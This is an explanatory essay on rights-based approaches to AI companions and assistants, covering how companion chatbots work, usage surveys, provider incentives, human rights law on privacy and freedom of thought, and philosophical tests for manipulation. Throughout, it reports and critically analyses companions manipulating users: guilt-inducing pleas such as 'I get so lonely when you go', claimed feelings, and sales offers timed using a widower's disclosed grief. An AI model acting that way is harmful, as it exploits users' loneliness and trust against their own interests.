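# Rights-based approaches to AI companions and assistants: autonomy, privacy and psychological safety

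## What are AI companions, and what is a rights-based approach?

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for a continuing personal relationship, such as friendship, romance or emotional support. Some chatbots are designed for this, and the best known are Replika and Character.AI. People also use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for personal conversations, such as talking through a divorce, as well as for tasks like writing emails and fixing code. Taking a rights-based approach to either kind of product means first establishing what users are entitled to, then who must secure it and what users can do when they don't receive it. These rights belong to the people who use chatbots. Whether an AI system could have rights of its own is a separate question, and users' claims do not depend on the answer.

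### How a chatbot becomes a companion

Every current companion runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The model by itself has no name and no record of past conversations, so developers add both.

An AI companion starts with a persona. The developer or the user writes instructions that give the model a name, a temperament, a backstory and a role in the user's life, and the software sends those instructions to the model along with each conversation. Dedicated apps usually add a face and a voice.

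The second addition is persistent memory. The software saves what the user has disclosed, often with inferences about the user's moods and preferences. When a related subject comes up, it adds the matching entries to the text that the model processes. *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (2026), an article from the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, describes a Replika user who had mentioned that a friend was visiting for several days. Six weeks later, the chatbot sent a message asking whether the friend had got home safely. Users have told researchers that such moments made them feel seen or heard, and some said that they disclosed more than they meant to as a result.

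A companion also replies at any hour, usually at once, and does not end the conversation. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie compares this to the endless feed on social media, which gives people no natural stopping point. Some companions also write first. A timer starts the model while the user is away, and the model either generates a message or sends nothing, depending on its instructions.

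Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the source code of twelve open-source projects, including four built as companions and four built as assistants. Both groups used the same mechanisms for memory, timed wake-ups and unprompted messages. The assistants used them to keep track of tasks. The companions more often stored the model's own inferences about the user and the relationship, and treated the relationship itself as sufficient reason to send a message. The effect of a user's request to be left alone also varied widely between systems. In some, code blocked further messages. In others, the only safeguard was a written instruction that the model might not follow. Users could not tell from the conversation which safeguard a system had. The researchers did not run the software and could not inspect commercial products, whose code is secret, so their findings concern what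 developers build into such systems, not how often it goes wrong.

The last factor is training, which affects assistants as much as companions. After a model has learned to continue text, developers typically ask people to rate sample replies, then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, note that these ratings come from short, isolated exchanges, while people go on to use the product for months. A warm or flattering reply may score well in a single exchange, even if receiving such replies every day isn't good for the user. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, which is conduct that invites a personal bond, such as simulating feelings or claiming lived experience.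 The scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. A language model did the scoring, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's score. The trend suggests that ordinary assistants have been behaving more like companions, even without being marketed that way.

### Who uses them, and which products

A report on EU consumer law by a Sciences Po law clinic and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, covers only AI systems sold for ongoing, relationship-like interaction. It identifies four features that these products share: memory, humanlike design, constant availability, and "affective mirroring", which means reflecting the user's mood back in the reply. This scope is sensible for testing particular apps, but a definition based on marketing is a poor guide to where people actually go for emotional support.

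Most people who turn to AI for companionship use general-purpose assistants. Before starting a trial on the effects of relationship-seeking chatbots, Kirk and colleagues surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults. Over the previous twelve months, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among those users, 68% had turned to general-purpose AI and only 5% to a product designed for companionship. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern among regular users. Its survey covered 467 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom who used text-based AI socially, for about five and a half hours a week on average. Asked to name their companion, 74.9% named a general-purpose model and 19.7% a dedicated app.

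The number of people this represents is harder to estimate. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 31% of those who used chatbots at least weekly used them for personal and emotional support. But their respondents came from an online panel, and 92.7% had used a chatbot at some point, compared with 58% nationally in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Ipsos found that 35% of the public used chatbots weekly. If 31% of that group seek emotional support, the total is about one UK adult in nine. Enock and Margetts also found that 20.2% of their whole sample had tried a dedicated companion, far more than Kirk's team found. But they had asked about any past use, and nearly a third of those people had used one only once or twice.

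American estimates also vary with the question. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites a nationally representative survey in which 16% of US adults had used AI for social companionship. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* describes a May 2026 YouGov survey with a broader question, in which 27% of adult internet users had social or emotional interactions with systems such as ChatGPT. When the pollsters questioned 1,000 of these users in more depth, 31% considered the chatbot a friend and 39% occasionally told it things they would not tell other people. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all.

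Young people report similar levels of use. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so the typical young user has other people to talk to. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers warned that the survey cannot establish whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI use makes people lonelier, or something else explains both.

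Despite these figures, only a small share of chatbot traffic is personal. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Anthropic estimates that 2.9% of Claude conversations are "affective", a category that covers emotional support, advice and companionship. These findings are consistent with the surveys, which count people rather than messages or conversations. Someone who asks fifty questions about spreadsheets and one about a failing marriage can count as a personal user in a survey while adding little to the personal share of traffic. The number of people matters more for a rights-based approach, because one conversation is enough to give a company confidential information. The traffic figures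 do show that rules for assistants will mostly apply to conversations unrelated to companionship.

### Why providers gain from attachment

Providers earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which depend on users coming back. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie says that a closer emotional bond is more lucrative for the provider. Competition strengthens this incentive, and *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports that the number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 by July 2025. Its analysis of recorded and annotated interfaces from five popular apps found substantial use of "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, along with game-like features that reward continued use.

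Providers' incentives depend on how they charge. Each reply costs the provider money to compute, so a subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee and talks all night is expensive to serve. A provider that charges this way wants subscribers to renew, and attachment encourages them to do so whether or not it lengthens conversations. A provider that sells advertising or charges for extra features also gains from longer use. In both cases, users' wellbeing affects revenue only to the extent that unhappy users leave, and people do not reliably stop using products that are bad for them.

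*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that providers should be fiduciaries, which means they would be legally required to put users' interests before their own, as lawyers and trustees must for the people they serve. They would have to disclose conflicts of interest and stop judging products purely by how much people use them. Unlike human rights, which people have regardless of the relationship, a fiduciary duty depends on a relationship of trust.

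### What a rights-based approach asks

The vocabulary of rights-based approaches comes from international development. In 2003 United Nations agencies agreed on a common understanding of the approach. *Human Rights-Based Approach* summarises it in a guide from UNDG, the UN's group of development agencies. The approach identifies "rights-holders", who have claims, and "duty-bearers", who must meet them, and it directs aid towards strengthening both. With chatbots, the user is the rights-holder. The duty-bearers are the state, which must secure rights through law and enforcement, and the company, whose design decisions determine whether users enjoy them. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, treat protecting rights as primarily the state's duty, and count that duty among the main justifications for states to regulate risks.

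A rights-based approach sets a minimum level of protection for each person that nobody may trade away for a larger total benefit. Suppose a memory feature makes most users slightly happier but puts a few at risk of having their most damaging secrets leaked. Someone weighing only overall welfare might approve it. Under a rights-based approach, the benefit to most users doesn't justify the risk to the few, and the provider has to protect those few or withdraw the feature.

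Most rights allow limits, which human rights law tests for proportionality. A limit must pursue a legitimate aim and actually serve it, it must intrude no more than any equally effective alternative would, and its benefit must justify the harm to the person affected. For example, a provider might scan private conversations for signs of suicide. This intrudes on privacy to protect life, and a narrow automated check could pass the test, but keeping the results to target advertisements would fail it.

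The final element is a remedy. The Asia Pacific Forum, a network of national human rights institutions, says duty-bearers must respect, protect and fulfil rights. This means they must not violate rights, must stop others from violating them, and must take steps to ensure people can enjoy them. When duty-bearers fail, rights-holders are entitled to appropriate redress. For a chatbot user, that could mean deletion of stored data, an order to change the product, or compensation.

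An example shows how a rights-based approach differs from the alternatives. A widower tells a companion app about his late wife. The provider stores what he says and uses it to time evening messages that bring him back to the app. He has bought nothing and has no diagnosable injury.

A risk-based regulator would first ask which category the product belongs to. The European Union's AI Act works this way and, as Orwat and colleagues explain, generally treats chatbots as "limited risk" systems subject mainly to transparency obligations. Unless the messages fall under the Act's ban on harmful manipulation, the provider must do little more than make clear that the widower is talking to a machine. Under consumer protection law, an authority would ask whether the practice distorted a decision he made as a customer. BEUC notes that the EU's rules on unfair practices tie this to a specific transaction,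 so the authority would have to argue that returning to the app counts as one. Under voluntary ethics, the provider may have published a commitment to user wellbeing, but it can rewrite the commitment and he cannot enforce it. Under a rights-based approach, his privacy and autonomy are at stake as soon as the provider uses his grief in this way, and he does not have to prove injury first. The provider has to justify the practice or stop, and he has somewhere to complain.

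Critics of risk-based regulation think that sorting AI systems by risk leaves some rights unprotected. In *The EU’s AI Act at a Crossroads for Rights*, Tasioulas and Green (2023) objected to the draft Act, arguing that nobody can list in advance every use of AI that threatens serious rights violations. They noted that the draft classed software that ranked patients for emergency care as high-risk, but not software that ranked requests for routine appointments, even if it discriminated against women. *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* contrasts the Act with the EU's earlier data privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which it considers more rights-based. The campaign group Access Now goes further, holding that rights are non-negotiable and cannot be weighed against companies' interests.

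That last claim is too strong, because proportionality is a form of weighing and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises a freedom to conduct a business. A narrower, defensible claim is that profit alone does not justify an intrusion, and that the company does not get the final say on whether its reasons are good enough.

The more serious difficulty is vagueness. Orwat and colleagues show that dignity and privacy have no agreed measurements, so somebody has to decide what each requires of a given system and how much interference is tolerable. They worry that under the AI Act many of these choices pass to bodies without democratic legitimacy. A rights-based approach requires the same choices. Designers cannot use it to decide how warm a chatbot may be until someone has worked out which rights apply to a conversation with a machine and what counts as interfering with them.

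## Which human rights apply to a conversation with a machine?

The main human rights treaties are older than chatbots, so lawyers must work out how their general wording applies. Two United Nations treaties from 1966 cover most of the world: the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR). Europeans can also rely on the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter. Together, these texts protect privacy, mental integrity, freedom of thought, health and freedom of expression, and a conversation with a chatbot can involve all five. Courts have long experience with privacy but almost none with freedom of thought, which would protect users most strongly.

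### Privacy and mental integrity

Article 17 of the ICCPR prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. Article 8 of the European Convention guarantees respect for private and family life, home and correspondence. A conversation with an AI companion fits within both. Its content is private, and it works much like correspondence even if the recipient isn't human. Privacy is at stake when a provider keeps the messages, lets staff read them, shares them with advertisers, or uses them to infer something the user never typed, such as a pregnancy.

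States may limit the right to privacy. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows interference that has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for a listed purpose, such as preventing crime or protecting health. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits only arbitrary or unlawful interference. In practice, courts ask whether the interference is proportionate. This flexibility suits companion chatbots, which cannot work without processing intimate information. Data protection law, which a later section covers, turns the general right into detailed rules.

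Mental integrity has a shorter legal history. Article 3 of the EU Charter gives everyone the right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report by the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, notes that some lawyers read such clauses as a right against "significant, non-consensual interference with one's mind", including manipulation. Shaheed added that the relevant courts had not yet elaborated on the point. A company could argue that the drafters had medical treatment in mind, since the rest of Article 3 concerns medicine and biology. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law.

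The European Convention has no separate article on mental integrity, but the European Court of Human Rights has found similar protection in Article 8, which covers private life. In *Bensaid v. United Kingdom* (2001), a man with schizophrenia argued that removal to Algeria would make him relapse. He lost, but the court accepted that mental health is a crucial part of private life. That reasoning could support a claim by a user whose illness a chatbot made worse, but it would give much less support to someone whom a chatbot had steered into a decision without making them ill.

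### Freedom of thought

Article 18 of the ICCPR gives everyone "the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion". Lawyers have mostly used it to protect religion, but it also covers thought "on all matters", according to General Comment 22 (1993) from the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the Covenant. The Committee also explained that the article permits no limitations on freedom of thought. Governments cannot suspend this freedom even in a national emergency.

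Despite that status, the right to freedom of thought has been used very little. Shaheed found that the Committee had, with one possible exception, decided complaints about freedom of thought under other rights, and that the European Court had also avoided the right. The *Nordic-Baltic Statement on freedom of religion and belief* (2021), delivered when he presented his findings, endorsed his view that the right's scope remains underdeveloped. His report was the UN system's first attempt to set out that scope in full. It proposes four attributes, which are his reading of scattered sources and not settled law.

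The first attribute is the freedom not to reveal one's thoughts. Nobody forces users to confide in a companion, so an ordinary conversation does not breach it. Inference is harder to classify. Suppose a system infers from a woman's late-night messages that she is thinking of leaving her husband, which she has deliberately not mentioned. The system is only guessing, but the guess may be right, and she had no say in it. Some scholars also argue that diaries and search histories are part of thinking. If so, the case is even stronger for a chat log in which someone works through a problem. Shaheed was wary of this argument. Absolute protection for such records would complicate criminal justice, since no warrant could justify reading them, and the right to privacy already gives them qualified protection.

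People also have a right not to be punished for their thoughts, whether actual or inferred. Shaheed includes fantasies and intentions that a person never carries out, and would count punishment as a violation even if the inference was wrong. This matters for companions because people tell them about things they would never do. For example, an employer would be punishing a worker for her thoughts if it obtained her chat logs and dismissed her for daydreaming about sabotage.

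Most disputes about chatbots concern the third attribute, protection from impermissible alteration of thought. Shaheed divides such alteration into coercion, which works by force or threats; modification, which changes the brain directly, for example with drugs or electrical stimulation; and manipulation, which works through a person's psychology. A chatbot can use only words, images and sound, and it rarely threatens anyone, so manipulation is the most likely accusation. Ordinary persuasion is allowed. ODIHR's *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, stresses that the right does not make anyone immune to other people's ideas. A chatbot may therefore tell a user that he is wrong about vaccines and try to change his mind.

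To separate persuasion from manipulation, Shaheed suggests asking whether the person freely agreed to the practice, knowing what it involved; whether a reasonable person would have noticed the attempt at influence; whether the influencer exploited a position of power; and whether the influence did harm or was meant to. Some commentators think harm is what distinguishes manipulation from acceptable influence, while others think it only makes manipulation worse. The philosophical accounts of manipulation in the next section differ in a similar way.

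Companions complicate concealment more than any other factor. A user can know that she is talking to software without knowing that it is designed to keep her subscribed. A notice saying "you are talking to an AI" does not disclose that aim.

The last attribute is an environment in which people can think freely. States would have to help create it, perhaps by teaching people how these products work. Shaheed considers the content of this attribute uncertain, and some of the people he consulted feared that governments would use such a duty to justify controlling information. A ministry with the power to decide which chatbot opinions are good for free thought would threaten that freedom more than most chatbots do.

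### Why it matters that one right is absolute

When someone invokes a qualified right such as privacy, a court asks whether there was an interference and then whether it was justified. If the right is absolute and the court finds an interference, the claimant wins, however good the reasons for the interference were.

An AI companion might try to frighten a user into quitting smoking by inventing a friend who died of lung cancer. If the user claimed a violation of privacy, the provider could at least cite the benefit to his health. That defence would fail if the invention counted as manipulation of thought. Shaheed says that influence which undermines rational decision-making may violate the right to freedom of thought even where most people would welcome the result.

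Because freedom of thought is protected absolutely, judges have a reason to define it narrowly. If every sly advertisement interfered with it, states would have to ban them all. The dispute is therefore over which interferences with a person's mind call for absolute protection and which should be handled under the right to privacy.

ODIHR summarises criteria from the legal scholars Sjors Ligthart and Naomi van de Pol for assessing interference with a person's thoughts. One is severity, which depends on how serious and significant the mental effects are and how much the person has at stake in keeping that part of their mind private. The stakes are high for political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. Another is method, since brainwashing is worse than argument. They also consider how much control people keep over their own thoughts afterwards, and whether the method undermined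 that control or bypassed it. The last is vulnerability, since children, elderly people, people with mental disabilities and prisoners need more protection, and anyone facing a large imbalance of power may need it too. All of these criteria depend on the context of the case.

On these criteria, most of what companion providers do to keep customers looks like a matter for privacy. Users can ignore a pushy message, and it usually affects only a purchase or how they spend an evening. Absolute protection becomes plausible when a system tries to shape an isolated person's beliefs for months, without telling them, using what they have confided. Susie Alegre and Aaron Shull give more weight to these features in their proposed legal test for unlawful manipulation, which ODIHR also sets out. Under their test, courts would consider how intense and how long the exposure was, whether the influencer targeted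 weaknesses using "insider knowledge" drawn from data, and whether the person had a practical ability to say no. A companion with persistent memory could raise concerns on all three points.

Neither set of criteria is weighted, so a judge who cares most about vulnerability and one who cares most about control could apply the same list to the same chatbot and disagree.

### Health, and the freedom to talk to a chatbot at all

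Article 12 of the ICESCR recognises everyone's right to "the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health". States must work towards this as far as their resources allow, a looser obligation than the duty not to read people's letters. However, the UN committee that monitors the treaty considers it a violation if a state fails to regulate businesses that damage people's health (General Comment 14, 2000). ODIHR considers young people and people with mental health problems particularly at risk from companion chatbots, and calls for immediate regulation, including bans on certain uses. The United States, home to many of the largest chatbot companies, has signed the ICESCR but never ratified it.

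The right to health can also support access to chatbots. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, points out that people may claim access to AI services as part of this right where those services are better than the alternative. Someone who finds a chatbot helpful while waiting months for a first therapy appointment has a health interest in keeping it.

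Users also have rights that limit how far the state may go to protect them. Article 19 of the ICCPR guarantees the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds" through any medium a person chooses. People seek information when they ask a chatbot about abortion or antidepressants, and they express themselves when they tell it about a divorce. For some, the conversation is also a way of thinking. Shaheed quotes the Supreme Court of Canada's observation that thoughts often take definite shape only when people express them.

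A state that bans romantic companions, or orders every chatbot to end any conversation about suicide, is restricting what adults may say and ask, so it needs a clear law and must show that the restriction is necessary for a purpose such as protecting public health. Adults who want a romantic companion do not have to prove that it is good for them. Monitoring can also restrict speech. ODIHR cites evidence that people avoided certain online searches after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of government surveillance, and users who expect a chatbot to report them may likewise avoid certain questions. However, freedom of expression does not entitle anyone to a particular answer. It is a claim against the state, so a company may decide that its chatbot will not discuss a subject.

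### How duties on states reach companies

These treaties bind states, not companies. They affect companies mainly through the state's duty to protect people from other private parties. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private employer read messages that an engineer had sent to his fiancée and his brother on a work chat account, and then dismissed him. The engineer could not take the employer to the European Court, which hears cases only against states. He brought a case against Romania instead and won, because its courts had not properly protected his privacy. A chatbot user could follow the same route, but it is slow because the user must first go through the national courts, and a successful case ends in a judgment against the government, not the company.

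The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address companies directly. They ask every company to avoid infringing human rights, look for harm its products might cause before it happens, and help put right any harm it does cause. Applying this to freedom of thought, Shaheed says technology companies should assess whether a feature might violate the right, especially for vulnerable people, and choose a more compliant design if so. He says they should also publish regular reports and let independent researchers examine their products.

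No court enforces the Guiding Principles, and Shany doubts that they have had much effect. He writes that some major AI companies have only very general human rights policies, without explaining which rights apply to which products, and tend not to offer an independent complaints mechanism. He adds that human rights bodies generally wait for a victim to come forward, but the effects of AI are often spread thinly over many people and hard to see. For example, a user won't complain about how a companion timed its messages if she doesn't know that the timing was deliberate.

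In September 2024 the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention, opened a newer treaty on AI and human rights for signature. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. According to the Council of Europe, the convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three member states, have ratified it. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs all three of those member-state ratifications.

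If it enters into force, the convention would cover public authorities and private bodies acting for them. Each party would also have to address the risks from other private companies, but could choose how. According to declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply those principles and obligations by implementing its AI Act, although it adds that other EU laws may contribute. This would probably give an AI companion user in Paris or Warsaw little new protection, since the Act requires not much more than transparency from most chatbots.

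### Whether users need new rights

Some scholars think the existing list of rights is too short. In 2017, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four new or redefined rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity, the last of which would protect a person's sense of being the same person over time. They were writing about devices that read or stimulate the brain. Under their definition, a threat to mental integrity must involve direct access to a person's neural signals and manipulation of them, without consent and with harmful results, so a chatbot that talks someone into a breakdown would not qualify.

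Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete data that a headset had recorded from the brain of Guido Girardi, a former senator. A rule about brain data might not have protected him if he had typed his thoughts into a companion app instead.

In 2014, Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued for a right to mental self-determination, focusing on how a person is influenced rather than on the device used. They considered influences that people process consciously and without coercion, such as arguments, presumptively legitimate. That test applies fairly well to chatbots because it does not depend on contact with the brain. Nita Farahany, in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), calls for a right to cognitive liberty, meaning self-determination over one's own brain and mental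 experiences. She would establish it largely by updating how courts interpret privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. But Farahany also told Shaheed's consultation that "thought" means cognition with rich content, as distinct from emotions and preferences. On that definition, much of what people reveal to an AI companion would fall under privacy rather than the absolute right to freedom of thought.

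Shany proposes something broader, an international AI bill of human rights with seven principles, which states and others would first develop through non-binding standards. He argues that existing documents on AI are either too abstract to guide anyone or so technical that they no longer refer to rights. He also worries that judges will stretch old treaties too far by applying them to problems their drafters never imagined.

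The usual reply is that existing rights already provide enough protection and that new ones dilute them. Shany acknowledges that many human rights specialists fear this "rights inflation". They also see a legal risk in admitting a gap, because a company or government could then argue that its past conduct broke no rule. Bublitz himself argued similarly in 2022, when he urged campaigners to stop lobbying for one prominent package of "neurorights", partly because it encouraged rights inflation and treated the brain as more special than it is.

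Chatbots mostly don't call for a new right, because freedom of thought already exists and has stronger protection than any new right is likely to receive. Its content still needs to be defined, which the Human Rights Committee could do in a general comment. Shaheed has called for one, as have Alegre and Shull. A new right would not solve the enforcement problem either, because it would still bind states rather than companies. Shany's proposal is more useful here than the others, since detailed standards would at least let a company know what to check.

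### A bereavement and a subscription offer

A widower tells a companion app about his late wife. The app stores the date of her death and infers that he is loneliest late on Sunday evenings. It offers him a premium subscription with voice calls at 11 p.m. on the Sunday nearest the anniversary, and he buys it.

His privacy is clearly engaged. He disclosed his wife's death so he could talk about her, and the provider used it to sell him a subscription. The practice is hard to justify as proportionate because the provider could have advertised on any other evening without using his grief. The provider may reply that he accepted its terms of service, but agreeing that an app may remember things is not the same as agreeing that it may choose his worst night of the year to sell to him.

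Freedom of thought is harder to judge. On Shaheed's factors, the widower probably did not consent to the timing of the offer. He could see that it was an offer, but not why it had come that night, and the provider knew far more about him than he knew about the provider. The harm may be no more than a monthly fee. Shaheed raises concerns about two similar practices: Facebook's reported claim that it could identify when children felt "insecure" or "worthless", and Kenyan finance apps that allegedly mined phone data to find out when people were most vulnerable to predatory loans. He did not conclude that either violated the right. By Ligthart and van de Pol's criteria, the widower's vulnerability counts in his favour, but the effect was limited and he could have closed the window. His complaint more likely belongs under the right to privacy. His claim under freedom of thought would be much stronger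 if the companion had spent months persuading him that only it understood his loss, and the provider had then put their conversations behind a paywall.

The right to mental integrity might also apply if a court treated the sales offer as a significant interference with the bereaved user's mind, but no court has yet said where that threshold lies. The right to health is relevant if such offers foreseeably make bereaved users ill. The user's freedom of expression affects the remedy. An order forbidding companions to remember a death would stop the sales tactic, but he would also lose the conversations he came for. A ban on using such disclosures to time or target sales would preserve those conversations.

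The state must protect him with a law that controls this use of what he disclosed, and a court or regulator that can enforce it. Under the Guiding Principles, the provider should have spotted the risk when it connected its memory system to its sales system. It should now stop the practice, refund him and give him a way to complain. If the app runs on another company's model, that company should use whatever influence it has over the app's developer, because the Principles also make firms responsible for harm directly linked to their products through business partners. Only the state's duties are binding under human rights law. What he can demand from either company depends on how far his country has turned these rights into ordinary legislation.

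## When does a chatbot's influence violate a user's autonomy?

If manipulation can violate freedom of thought, as Shaheed argues, courts need a way to recognise it. So far they have only unranked lists of factors. Philosophers have tried to explain what manipulation is and why it wrongs people. Many of their explanations appeal to autonomy, a person's capacity to form her own beliefs, values and choices and to act on them. These explanations conflict even in minor cases, such as a goodbye.

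Suppose a woman has been chatting with a companion app for an hour and writes that she is going to bed. A neutral reply would be "Goodnight." A warm one might be "Goodnight! I loved hearing about your sister. Good luck with the interview." The app could also plead with her: "You're leaving already? I get so lonely when you go. Please stay." She feels bad and stays for another half-hour.

### What autonomy requires

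In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A drug addict may crave a dose and also wish that the craving did not rule him. If he gives in, he does what he wants, but he acts on a desire he would rather not have. Gerald Dworkin argued similarly in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) that people are autonomous when they identify with the influences that motivate them, provided that nobody has manipulated them into doing so. Used as a test for chatbots, this means asking whether the user, after thinking it over calmly, would be content to have been moved by the chatbot's reply.

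Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) apply the same distinction to product design in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. Someone who craves a cigarette may also want to stop smoking, and giving her one satisfies the craving at the expense of her wish to quit. Knox and colleagues suspect that AI companions do harm partly because developers build them to satisfy what users want in the moment.

*Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out a well-known weakness of the endorsement test. The woman's calm judgement may itself be a product of months with the companion. She would then have to examine that judgement too, then the judgement behind it, and so on without end. The usual fix is to require that her reflection be free of distorting influences, but then nobody can apply the test without first knowing which influences distort.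 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Dworkin later adopted a weaker requirement: people need not identify with their motives, as long as they can change their preferences and put the change into effect. With chatbots, this is easier to check than endorsement, because one can see whether a user who has decided to log off is able to.

*Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, another Stanford Encyclopedia entry, describes Thomas Hill's example of a "Deferential Wife", who wears what her husband likes, moves cities for his job and counts her own interests as less important than his. She is content with this, so she passes Frankfurt's test, but many feminists do not accept that she is autonomous. In 2000, Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar grouped the alternative accounts under the name "relational autonomy". In causal versions, relationships and social conditions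 strengthen or stunt a person's capacity to govern herself. In constitutive versions, some of those conditions, such as having a wide enough range of significant options, are part of autonomy itself. The resulting test is whether the relationship, over time, leaves her with the self-respect, skills and real alternatives she needs to run her own life.

One of this account's main claims is that people become autonomous through parents, teachers and friends, not in isolation, so it does not condemn dependence as such. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys extend the point to AI companions in their forthcoming article *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (2027). They think companions can support autonomy when people use them to seek connection and work out who they are.

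### What counts as manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. "Covertly" means the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it. Their test is therefore whether the woman could easily see what was influencing her. They think concealment matters because people can take an influence into account once they know about it.

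Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) defines a statement or action as manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. The influence need not be secret. Sunstein objects to manipulation because it disrespects people's autonomy and dignity, and because the resulting choices may serve the manipulator's welfare instead of their own. The test here is whether the reply gives the woman something to consider.

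A third approach treats a chatbot's reply as manipulative if it succeeds because of a weakness in the user, such as loneliness or a tendency to feel guilty. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a Stanford Encyclopedia entry, traces this approach to Joel Rudinow, who in 1978 defined manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Knox and colleagues cite research in which Replika users described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. Some companions made this worse by describing themselves as hurt or afraid.

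Teo and colleagues add that such weaknesses can develop through the interaction itself, and call these "emergent vulnerabilities". After six months of nightly conversations, a confident user with plenty of friends may find it hard to ignore a plea from the chatbot. A provider that screened for vulnerable customers only at registration would miss this user.

### Applying the tests to three farewells

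| Test | Neutral | Warm | Plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | No objection | No objection if she is glad of the kindness | Violates autonomy if she would reject guilt as a reason to stay |
| Relational autonomy | No objection | Usually none, and it may encourage her | Depends on how often it happens and who else is in her life |
| Hidden influence | No objection | Manipulative if the provider secretly tuned it to exploit a weakness | Only an attempt if she sees through it |
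| Reflective choice | No objection | No objection, since it asks nothing of her | Manipulative |
| Exploited weakness | No objection | Manipulative only if it works through a weakness such as loneliness | Manipulative if it works through her guilt or loneliness |

The neutral reply is acceptable under every test, and each test gives some ground for objecting to the plea. But the plea's wording alone is enough to condemn it only under Sunstein's test. The other tests require facts about the woman, her life or the provider, which a regulator with only a transcript would not have.

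The hidden-influence test gives the strangest result, because it implies that a guilt trip is too obvious to be manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that people who use guilt openly have usually tried and failed to hide what they are doing, so they have only attempted to manipulate. That reply is strained. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people call nagging and peer pressure manipulation even though both are obvious to their targets. An older account by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King fits better because it counts some open pressure as manipulation. Their example is a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient can refuse, but doing so is awkward. The chatbot's plea works in the same way, by making it unpleasant to leave.

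Concealment still matters, because the woman can see the plea without seeing its purpose. It also makes the tests give different results for the warm farewell. The provider might have tried twenty farewells on its customers and kept the one that brought back the most lonely users the next day. That message might be entirely kind, and Sunstein's test gives little reason to object to it, since the woman goes to bed as she intended. Under the hidden-influence test it could be manipulation, because she cannot find out that the company chose those words to work on her loneliness. Another company might send the same message without that aim, and only internal records would show the difference.

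The warm farewell and the plea also both describe feelings. If the software has none, "I loved hearing about your sister" is as false as "I get so lonely", and Rudinow's definition covers deception. A user who knows the lines are false may enjoy both as fiction, and few people think it wrong for a play to work on the audience's emotions. The comparison with a play is weaker for the plea, which uses the fiction to change how she spends her evening.

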